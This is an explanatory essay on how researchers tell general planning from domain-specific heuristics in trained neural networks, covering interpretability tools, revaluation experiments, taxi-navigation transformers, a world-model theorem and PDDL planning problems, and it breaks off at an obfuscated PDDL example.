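# Telling general planning apart from domain-specific heuristics in trained neural networks

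## What planning is, what a heuristic is, and why behaviour alone can mislead

In psychology and artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do by first working out what the available options would lead to. A delivery driver who compares two routes before setting off is planning, while one who follows the signs at each junction is using a rule of thumb, or heuristic, and will usually still arrive.

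It is hard to tell whether a trained neural network is planning or using heuristics. A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, come from training on examples or from trial and error, not from rules written by a programmer. Such networks can play strong chess and solve box-pushing puzzles. Nobody specifies in advance whether a network should look ahead, and we can't tell from its moves alone whether it does. We need to ask both whether a network plans at all and whether its planning is general, meaning that it works across domains with different rules, including domains absent from training. A network could plan very well in chess and be unable to plan in any other game.

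### The terms, on a five-by-five grid

An agent (whatever chooses the moves) moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, on a grid of 25 cells. S marks its start, G its goal and # a wall.

```
. . . . .
. # # . .
S . . # G
. # # . .
. . . . .
```

A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the present situation to an action or a value without working out the consequences. For example, the rule "if the goal lies to the right, move right" never fails on an empty grid, but if the path to the right is a dead end two cells long, the agent ends up pushing against a wall. Heuristics can also be much subtler. In chess, a knight fork is a knight move that attacks two pieces at once, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network could learn to play forks purely from what they look like on the board.

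Look-ahead means representing future moves or states and using them to choose the present move. It may cover a single line of play, such as predicting that the third of three moves right would hit a wall and so not starting along that route. Search is look-ahead that generates and compares several lines. On this map, it would find the straight line blocked and an open route over the top that takes eight moves, as does the route round the bottom. Both look-ahead and search depend on a world model, an internal representation that predicts how actions change the situation. Here the world model has to predict that moving right from the third cell of the middle row changes nothing. It might be an explicit simulator or a pattern in the weights, and a network could contain one without using it to choose moves.

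Planning, then, is choosing an action by forming possible future action sequences, judging their predicted consequences and acting on the result.

A system that plans usually has to use heuristics too, because there are too many possible action sequences to search them all. With K options at each of N steps there are K^N sequences, so even a toy map with four directions and eight moves has 65,536. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes heuristic search, which expands only part of the tree of possibilities and uses quick estimates of how good positions are for the rest. One scheme it covers searches to a certain depth and then uses habitual values for everything beyond. Finding heuristics inside a network therefore does not show that it fails to plan, because they may be estimating the value of positions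 where a search stops.

### Three conditions for planning

Older definitions in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, tied planning to an explicit world model that the designers had supplied or trained as a separate part. That rules out by definition any network without such a part. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to ask whether "model-free" agents, which have no explicit world model, can nevertheless learn to plan, so they loosened the requirement. On their account an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

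1. It forms plans, which are sequences of potential future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences, by whatever method.
3. The plans influence what it does.

On the grid, the network forms a plan if it represents "up, up, right, right, right, right, down, down" internally before the agent moves. It evaluates plans if it drops the straight route because of the wall at its end. The plan influences behaviour if changing the internal route would also change the agent's next step.

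Each condition can fail while the others hold. A network that has memorised one route per map and follows it has a plan that guides its actions, but it has not evaluated that plan. A network might also represent a sensible route as a by-product while some unrelated rule picks the moves. Bush and colleagues match their procedure to the conditions. In a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban, they look for representations of planned actions, watch how these form and develop, then intervene on them to see whether behaviour changes accordingly. Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions to identify. The researchers accept signs such as the agent avoiding or improving a bad plan, and their evidence for this is qualitative.

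All three conditions concern planning at the moment of choice, but planning can also happen earlier, during training. Suppose a search program solves a hundred thousand grid maps, and we then train a network to copy the program's first moves. The trained network answers instantly, and its answers reflect the program's extensive planning, but the network need not plan when it answers. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a similar proposal about people, in which a fast habitual system learns partly from computations that a slower planning system has already made.

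AlphaZero-style chess engines train a policy network, which takes a situation and outputs a probability for each available action, to favour the moves that an external search preferred. Jenner and colleagues ran the policy network from one such engine, Leela Chess Zero, without any search program, and it still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess. That strength could come from rules distilled from earlier searches, from a learned ability to look ahead internally, or from some of each, and we can't tell which from the network's speed of play.

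### Does it plan, and is the planning general?

Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | Works only on grids like the one above | Also works on problems with other rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not plan** | A network that has learned "step towards the goal, and go round a wall if one is adjacent" | A network that applies "take the move that makes things look most like the goal" to grids, sliding-tile puzzles and block stacking |
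| **Plans** | A network that compares routes on any five-by-five map, but goes on planning single steps when the rules change so that each move slides the agent until it hits something | A program that accepts the written rules of any puzzle and searches for a sequence of moves that solves it |

The top right-hand cell causes much of the trouble, because a crude rule can apply very widely. A system that does passably on many different tasks may be relying on such rules rather than planning. The bottom left-hand cell leads to the opposite mistake of treating good evidence of planning in one game as evidence of general planning. New maps are not new domains either, since every arrangement of walls on this grid has the same rules of movement. Handling all of them is not evidence that a network can handle sliding moves. People have written programs by hand that belong in the bottom right-hand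 cell, but that doesn't show whether any trained network belongs there.

### Counting the cases

Why not just test the network thoroughly and see? Counting shows how far that gets.

An open five-by-five grid has 25 possible starts and 24 remaining goals for each, which makes 600 start-goal pairs. A table that stores one correct move for each pair plays perfectly without planning. A perfect score on the open grid is therefore no evidence of planning, particularly if the network saw all 600 pairs in training.

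If five walls can go anywhere among the 25 cells, there are 53,130 ways to place them. Each leaves 20 free cells and 20 × 19 = 380 start-goal pairs, which makes 20,189,400 cases, a few of which have no solution because walls seal off the goal. A table with one move for each case would fit in about five megabytes, so storage alone does not rule out a lookup table. But if the network trained on 100,000 cases, about half of one per cent of the total, and then does well on new ones, it cannot be looking up the answers.

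It can still be using partial rules, though. Suppose the network looks only at the cells within two steps of the agent, of which there are at most 12, and at which of eight directions the goal lies in. That makes at most 4,096 patterns of free and blocked cells times eight directions, or 32,768 rules. Each rule covers some 600 cases on average, and together they give a move for every one of the 20 million. Many of those moves will be right. Some can't be. Compare the dead-end map with this one:

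```
. . . . #
. # . . .
S . . . G
. # . . .
. . . # #
```

The two maps are identical within two steps of S, but the best move is right on this map and up or down on the dead-end map. Any rule that uses only that neighbourhood must therefore get one of them wrong. How much this lowers the score on a random test depends on how often such pairs occur. A designer could also fix the failure by extending the rules to three steps, which would take more rules, and training could do the same. So a high average over random maps rules out the table, but the network could still be using a large set of local rules, actually comparing routes, or doing something in between.

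Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI systems in general in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals. They write that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut, and that the difference may appear only when conditions change.

Psychologists face the same problem when they study people. In a standard experiment called the two-step task, participants make one choice that leads, with some randomness, to a second choice, which may be rewarded. Someone who plans using a model of the task should take into account whether a reward came by a common or a rare path, while someone who merely repeats rewarded choices should not. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, some researchers have argued that sophisticated model-free learning could produce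 the pattern attributed to planning, and others that planning under wrong assumptions about the task could produce the pattern attributed to habit.

### Looking inside

Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which they can't do with a person. They have a handful of tools for this, and each supports only some conclusions.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, without written reasoning steps. The network takes in the grid map as numbers, transforms them through successive layers of units, and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. The numbers it computes along the way are the activations. The tools below either read activations or change them during the pass.

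A probe is a small classifier trained to read a specified piece of information from a network's activations. On the grid, a probe might try to predict, before the agent has moved, whether its route will cross the top right-hand corner. Success would suggest that the network has worked out something about its future path, unless the probe worked it out itself. Two common controls test for this. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board and measured how much better the probe on activations did. Barez and colleagues recommend training a probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can predict only by memorising them. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats an older warning that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses. Even a simple probe with good controls shows only that the information is present. The information may be left over from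 earlier processing and unused by later computation. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, since the network may encode it in a form the probe can't detect.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations on one input with those from another, to see how much the output depends on them. For example, we can copy the dead-end map and move the wall at the end of the corridor out of the way, so that going right becomes correct. We run the network on the open copy and save its activations, then run it on the dead-end map and overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones. If the agent now steps into the dead end, that component carried information about the blocked corridor, and the network was using it.

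*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the direction of the swap matters. Putting activations from the altered input into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting normal activations into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, corrupting only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests only for necessity will miss both. The results also hold only for the inputs chosen. Patching between these two maps finds components that respond to the end wall and misses any that work the same way on both maps. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of metric and of altered input could change the conclusions, and reported tentative evidence that some alterations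 make a model behave abnormally.

Ablation means removing or zeroing a part of the network to measure what it contributes. It is less precise than patching because zeroing a component destroys everything it carried, so a collapse in performance may mean only that the agent can no longer read the map. A small drop is also ambiguous, because other components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which this compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the drop understated the component's normal role. Some researchers set a component to its average activation instead of zero, because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

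Steering means adding to or scaling a network's activations or weights to push it towards a chosen behaviour. Suppose researchers find the direction in activation space associated with "route runs along the bottom", add it, and see the agent head downwards. This is evidence that the representation influences the agent's choice, but it doesn't show how the network chooses a route without steering. A strong enough push may also produce behaviour that the network would never produce on its own.

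Researchers often combine these tools to isolate a circuit, the set of connected internal parts that produces a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and say it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

### Arithmetic by many heuristics

Arithmetic provides an example from outside planning of networks reaching right answers through heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models to see how they solved problems such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models used neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers, but a "bag of heuristics".

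They began by patching, which meant replacing the activations of one component at a time with those from an unrelated sum, such as "21 + 17 =", while the model (Llama3-8B in the main experiments) worked on another. In this way they identified a circuit in which a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the middle and late layers produce the answer. With everything outside the circuit held at its average activation, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance by their measure. Probes could read the correct answer reliably only from the sixteenth layer onwards, which was further evidence that the middle and late layers produce it.

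Then they looked at single neurons. About 200 per layer, some 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the sums right, and plotting when each one became active showed recognisable patterns. One responded to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others responded to a first number that is even, or to two equal numbers. Each neuron raises the probability of a set of answers without doing any subtraction, and the correct answer gets the most of these increases. For example, if one neuron raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, another of results from 140 to 165, and a third of results that end in 8, the only number all three raise is 158, which is 226 − 68.

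An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to some rule of this sort. Ablation supported this interpretation. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule cut accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and did less harm to other sums. It makes sense that some accuracy remained, since several unrelated rules contribute to each answer. The paper reports two limits. The researchers defined the categories of rule by eye, and these models treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, so the column-by-column method that children learn was never easily available to them.

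Other researchers soon disputed this picture. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models represent numbers on a helix and add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix of the sum, which is an algorithm by any normal standard. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reported separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and took this as evidence of structured processing beyond heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) then sorted the literature into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp.

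The more recent *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) makes that division look less sharp. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds six and eight to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and turns 14 into February in later layers. Its activations also lay the months out in a circle, which probes can find, but the addition doesn't use that circle, so a probe can find structure that a computation doesn't use. The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in one layer. Ablating them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while ablating all the layer's other neurons left it at 86. The 28 fall into clusters, each tracking the sum in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron that responds to odd results looks like a crude heuristic on its own, but more like one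 component of a calculation when considered with the others. Whether to call the whole thing a bag of heuristics or an algorithm therefore depends partly on how many neurons one looks at together.

Reuse across formats does not distinguish planning from heuristics either. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as bare symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of heuristic neurons active in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed it in another, copying those neurons' activations from the successful run repaired most of the failures, including over 97 per cent of those in addition and subtraction. So heuristics can also work across several formats, although the underlying calculation was always the same.

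A harder test is whether the procedure extends past the cases that shaped it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a small Llama model with extra training on arithmetic. One could read the last digit of each input number from its activations, but hardly the last digit of the sum. Even with a better internal representation of the numbers, the model's accuracy collapsed once the numbers had more digits. This is the failure we would expect from rules fitted to a limited range of numbers. It is not quite proof, because longer numbers are harder to represent as well as harder to add, so a model that knew the procedure could still misread them.

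## Tests that change the goal or the map

A planner and an agent acting on well-trained habits make the same good choices while the world stays as it was in training, but they respond differently when it changes. Suppose an agent has learned to take the left-hand corridor because there is food at the end, and an experimenter then spoils the food or blocks the corridor. A planner that knows about the change works out that going left is no longer worthwhile and goes right on its next attempt. An agent acting on habit, meaning a preference built up from past rewards, still favours left until enough unrewarded trips weaken that preference. Psychologists call this kind of test revaluation. After training, they change the value of an outcome or where an action leads, and check whether choices adjust without further practice.

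The subject must learn about the change without practising the choice itself, because practice would give a habit time to adjust. These tests use only behaviour, so they work on rats, people and neural networks. Researchers have also given language models a different kind of test, which keeps the problem the same and changes only the names of things.

### Rats in mazes and at levers

The American psychologist Edward Tolman ran the classic experiments. In a 1930 latent-learning study, he and C. H. Honzik let some rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end, and the rats kept taking many wrong turns. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had always found food there, which showed that they had already learned the layout. In a detour study, a short, a medium and a long path led to the same food, and the short and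 medium paths shared their last stretch. A barrier on that stretch therefore blocked both paths. Rats that ran down the short path and met the barrier mostly went back and took the long path, whereas rats following their next-strongest habit would have tried the medium one.

Later recordings fit the idea that rats consider what lies ahead. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe work on place cells, brain cells that each respond to a particular location. When a rat pauses at a junction, activity in these cells sweeps forward along the paths the rat could take, and the sweeps closely match where it then goes.

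*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a more controlled test, outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for another flavour. Away from the levers, the experimenter pairs one flavour with illness. The rat then returns to the levers, which now deliver nothing, so pressing can't teach it that one of them has become worse. If pressing depends on a representation of the pellet it produces, the rat should avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness. If it depends only on how rewarding pressing each lever was in the past, the rat should press both equally. Using two levers controls for a general loss of interest. Rats typically pass this test early in training, but after extensive practice they can stop responding to the devaluation.

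### The two-step task

Devaluing a food gives only one informative test per animal. The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in 2011, repeats the test on every trial. The first choice is between option A, which normally leads to state a, and option B, which normally leads to state b. On a random 30 per cent of trials, the destinations swap. The chance of reward for each second choice drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so there is always more to learn.

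The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands unusually in state b, and wins. A simple habit learner credits the choice that came before the reward, so it becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner credits state b, raising its value from, say, 0.5 to 0.6, while the other state stays at 0.5. Since A leads to b 30 per cent of the time and B leads there 70 per cent of the time, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The planner should therefore switch to B, even though it just won by choosing A.

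Over many trials, the simple habit learner tends to repeat its first choice after a reward and change it after a failure, whichever transition occurred. The planner repeats its choice after a reward that followed a common transition or a failure that followed a rare one, and tends to switch otherwise. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the 2011 study found that people mix the two strategies.

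Planning gives almost no advantage in this version of the task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner tuned to maximise reward won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a similarly tuned habit learner on 55.8 per cent, against 50 per cent for choosing at random throughout. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning does not improve accuracy here. Training a network on the original task by reward alone would therefore do little to make it learn to plan. Akam and colleagues simplified the task by removing the second choice, making common transitions 80 per cent likely, and alternating which of the two states gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and which gave one 20 per cent of the time. In the simplified task, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the habit learner on 59.4 per cent.

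In this version, the simple habit learner, which ignores transitions by construction, showed the planner's pattern of repeats and switches. When it chose correctly, it tended to favour that option strongly already and so was likely to choose it again. Correct choices also tend to produce a reward after a common transition or a failure after a rare one, the two combinations after which a planner repeats its choice. Adding a term to the statistical analysis for whether the choice was correct removed this artefact.

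No such correction addresses their second objection, that habits can use a richer description of the situation. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that treats the last trial's result as a cue and learns a separate preference for each combination of state and outcome. It learns rules such as "if the last reward came in state a, choose A". Another simulated agent keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives rewards and always chooses the option associated with that state. Neither agent works out where an option leads, yet both produce behaviour that looks like planning even in the corrected analysis. Both also win more often than the simple habit learner, so long training on the task encourages these shortcuts.

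One remedy is to change the map as well as the rewards. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which common and rare transitions occasionally swap. A rule like "reward in a, so choose A" becomes wrong after each reversal, while a planner that tracks the transitions can still do well.

The same ambiguity arises for the neural networks in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a model-free method to train recurrent networks, which can remember recent trials because they carry activations from one step to the next, and then froze the weights. In the two-step task, the frozen networks showed the planner's pattern, so model-free training had produced something more flexible than a simple habit. But a network could produce this pattern either by working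 out where each option leads or by tracking which state gives reward and applying a fixed rule. The fixed rule is enough if the transition probabilities never change in training.

### Stored predictions about the future

Even a subject that adjusts immediately when a reward changes may not be planning. Peter Dayan showed this in the 1990s with the successor representation, a stored table of where the agent expects to go. Each entry M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to state s′ that the agent expects when it starts in s and behaves as usual, with later visits counting for less. If R lists the reward in each state, T holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and γ is the discount on later rewards, then the value of each state is

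V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR.

*Reward Bases* sets out this derivation and explains that an agent that has stored M needs only one multiplication to get correct new values when R changes. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* adds that an agent can learn M from experience by the same model-free methods that build ordinary habits.

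In one chain of states, state 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, where the reward is 10. In another, state 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, where the reward is 1. With no discounting, the row of M for state 1 has ones in the columns for states 1, 3 and 5, and the row for state 2 has ones in the columns for 2, 4 and 6. So V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 1, and the agent prefers to start at state 1.

Next, the experimenter swaps the rewards. The agent starts at states 3 and 4, without returning to 1 or 2, and learns that R(5) = 1 and R(6) = 10. The rows of M for states 1 and 2 are still correct, so MR gives V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 10, and the agent switches to state 2 at once.

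If we then restore the original rewards and swap the transitions instead, so that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5, the agent again learns about the change by starting at 3 and 4. It corrects the rows for those two states, but it hasn't been back to 1 or 2, so the row for state 1 still predicts a visit to 5. The stored table therefore gives V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 1, and the agent chooses 1 over 2, although starting at 1 now earns 1 and starting at 2 earns 10.

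| What the agent stores | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the transitions swap |
|---|---|---|
| Only a value for each state | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| Expected future visits, M | 2 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| Single transitions, which it chains together when it chooses | 2 (right) | 2 (right) |

The stored table can also fail after a change of reward if the change makes an unused branch worth taking. Suppose state 3 had a side exit to a state 7 that the agent never used. Putting a reward of 50 there leaves V(1) unchanged, because M describes where the agent's old behaviour leads and M(1, 7) is therefore zero. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* lists changes of policy, alongside changes of transition, as the weak points of such an agent. Passing a test that only moves a reward along familiar routes is therefore weaker evidence of planning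 than passing one that changes which routes are best.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) looked for this signature in people. Participants learned sequences of states, learned about a change later in the sequences, and then chose between the starting points. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes this design with two three-step sequences, much like the chains above, and notes that researchers had traditionally taken both kinds of revaluation to measure planning. Participants adjusted better when the rewards changed than when the transitions did, as we would expect if people partly rely on stored predictions of which states will follow. This does not rule out planning, since a mixture of stored predictions and planning would also do worse after a change of transitions.

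Passing the transition test doesn't show when the planning happened. Kuperwajs and colleagues report evidence that people do some model-based computation when a reward arrives and some while resting between trials, so they may have computed the new values before making the choice.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used a model-free method to train recurrent networks to survive in simulated arenas. The agents have to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and each sees only a 9 by 11 window of a 96 by 96 grid. They first explore in widening loops, then return directly to food patches they have found, preferring patches with more food and fewer past encounters with predators. A linear decoder applied to a network's activations could predict the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline built from average movement.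 The researchers concluded that planning-like behaviour can emerge without an explicit world model.

The decoding result is weaker evidence than it looks. A successor representation also carries information about future positions, and so does the current position of an agent with regular habits. The researchers also trained some of the networks to predict their own current position, and decoding fell to chance when they removed this objective. The spatial code behind the claim therefore depended on a training signal other than reward. Removing the objective also hurt performance in large arenas, so the code was probably useful, but that doesn't show that the agents compared routes. A revaluation test would be more informative. For example, an experimenter could let the agent explore, block the direct way back to a known patch, let the agent see the block from a distance, and check whether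 it sets off by another route.

### Detours on a map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran a test similar to Tolman's detour study on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They represented each New York taxi journey as a start, a destination and a list of turns, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. They trained separate networks to predict the next turn on shortest routes, on shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and on random walks.

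By the tests then in use, the networks had learned the map. All of them produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time for start–destination pairs absent from training, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. A probe on the activations recovered the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues argued that checking only whether a network's next move is legal is too lenient. In a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows and seven columns, played until the board is full, a program that picks a column at random regardless of the board makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are almost never full. The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a network that has recovered the map should allow the same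 onward journeys after both. The shortest-path network scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test and the random-walk network 0.50. The maps reconstructed from each network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others.

Then they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving a valid route to the destination. The percentage of rides that still ended validly was as follows.

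| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths, varied street lengths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

One network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time but failed on a third of rides when one turn in a hundred went wrong, so it was not working out routes from a reliable map. A network trained on random walks held up well, and training on more varied routes helped more than training on good ones. The researchers found a similar difference in the board game Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games coped with forced moves but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

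A network can fail a detour because it lacks the map, because it has the map but loses its place, or because it has trouble with any route longer than those in training. To avoid the last problem, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changed the test pairs so that they would not require longer planning than the training data did.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a distinct pattern of activations for almost every intersection in the random-walk network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the current one from its pattern at least 90 per cent of the time. To check that the network used these patterns, they edited the activations in the middle of a ride so that the taxi's encoded position moved to a different intersection next to the destination. In 200 test scenes, the network then chose the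 turn that was correct from the new position 93 per cent of the time. It did so 8 per cent of the time when they inserted the pattern of a random intersection, and never without an edit. They also found that the network encoded the streets. Given an intersection and a move, a probe recovered the correct next intersection for 89 per cent of the cases held out from its training.

The researchers attribute the failures to weak localisation. The network has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in a space of 1,600 numbers, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can override it and lead to an illegal turn. This happens mostly late in long rides that are still far from the destination, a situation that accounts for 0.1 per cent of the positions in training. Repeated detours put the taxi in that situation. Strengthening the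 correct position signal after every move raised success on the detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The gain supports the explanation, although about three-quarters of the failures remained.

This reverses the earlier conclusion only for the random-walk network. In a network trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections to the same standard, and the network never completed the detour test. It produced excellent routes despite its weak map, which is a good reason not to infer a map from good routes.

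The random-walk network has a faithful map, but it doesn't seem to use the map to compare routes. Beckmann and colleagues found one mechanism that favours legal turns at the current intersection and another, which they call a goal compass, that favours turns towards the destination. Without the compass, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. Taking legal turns in roughly the right direction is a heuristic, even when the information about legal turns comes from an accurate internal map. The experiments don't rule out some look-ahead elsewhere in the network, but look-ahead isn't needed to explain the navigation Beckmann and colleagues describe. Networks trained on mazes may or may not do more with their maps.

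### Competence at many goals implies a world model

The shortest-path network raises the possibility that a system could be good at many goals without any model of its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this is impossible under certain conditions.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, each action's outcome probabilities never change, and the agent sees the complete state. The agent is a deterministic policy, a rule that picks an action based on the history so far and a goal. A goal is a sequence of conditions to satisfy in order, such as "reach the door, then press the switch", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability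 of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ of it from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

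The method infers transition probabilities from how the agent bets. Suppose a move to the right on an icy grid succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and we want to discover this number. We give the agent a goal it can satisfy in two ways: go up first and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts at the icy move, or go down first and then succeed more than k times in ten attempts. A competent agent chooses the likelier option. With k = 6, it goes down, because the probability of more than six successes is 65 per cent. With k = 7, it goes up, because the probability of at most seven successes is 62 per cent. From this switch, we can infer that the success rate is around 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole transition table.

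With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound allows an error of 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for depth 101. With P = 0.01 and depth 101, it allows an error of about 0.015, which is larger than P, so even a very capable agent may have learned nothing useful about rare events. At depth 1 there is no useful bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals about the immediate next state even if its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. The taxi network is consistent with the theorem because a single destination is a goal of depth 1.

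Real agents rarely meet a guarantee that covers every goal. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained an agent that failed completely at some goals at every depth they tested. The model recovered from the agent was still accurate on average, and its accuracy improved as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent only partly observes. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

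The theorem does not prove that an agent plans when it chooses, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that only looked up a search program's stored answers for every goal and situation would meet all the conditions. Similarly, a network can copy a search program's moves on grid maps without planning when it answers. Because the method uses only the agent's choices, offering bets to the lookup agent would recover the transition probabilities just as well as offering them to a planner.

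The goals in the theorem can vary widely, but they all belong to one environment with one set of transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues argue that generalising to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than generalising to new goals, because the agent must know which features of its environment cause which others. An agent could satisfy the theorem on the icy grid without knowing how to act after the ice melts.

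## Planning problems with the names removed

To test planning across different rules, researchers need to write the rules of many problems in one common form and give them all to the same system. The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, has served this purpose since 1998. The names in a PDDL problem are arbitrary, so as a control, researchers can replace every name with a random string without changing the problem.

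### A three-block problem

A PDDL problem has two parts. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can hold, called predicates, and the actions, each with its preconditions and effects. The task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand moves one block at a time between stacks on a table. Its four actions are to pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. Here is the definition of stacking.

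```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The hand must be holding x, and nothing can be on y. Afterwards x is on y, the hand is empty, and y is no longer clear. In the following task, c starts on top of a, and b starts by itself on the table.

```
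(:objects a b c)
(:init (ontable a) (on c a) (clear c)
       (ontable b) (clear b) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

The shortest plan has six actions: unstack c from a, put c down, pick up b, stack it on c, pick up a, stack it on b. Working on the two goals one at a time wastes actions in either order. If we put a on b first, we have to take it off again to move b. If we put b on c first, we bury a under both of them. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly.

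A classical planner is a program that reads these files and searches for a valid plan. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, but ten can stand in nearly 59 million, so planners use estimates to decide which states to explore first. One such estimate is calculated as if no action ever undid a fact. The hand then always counts as empty, so getting b onto c takes two steps (pick up b, stack it) and getting a onto b takes three (unstack c, pick up a, stack it). The estimate is therefore 5 steps, while the shortest plan takes 6. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.93 between this estimate and the length of the shortest plan across three domains. The planner calculates the estimate from the written rules, so it needs no training and works in any domain.

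The obfuscated version of the stacking action might look like this.

```
(:action qvt
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (lome ?x) (drix ?y))
  :effect (and (suv ?x ?y) (drix ?x) (pahk)
               (not (lome ?x)) (not (drix ?y))))
```

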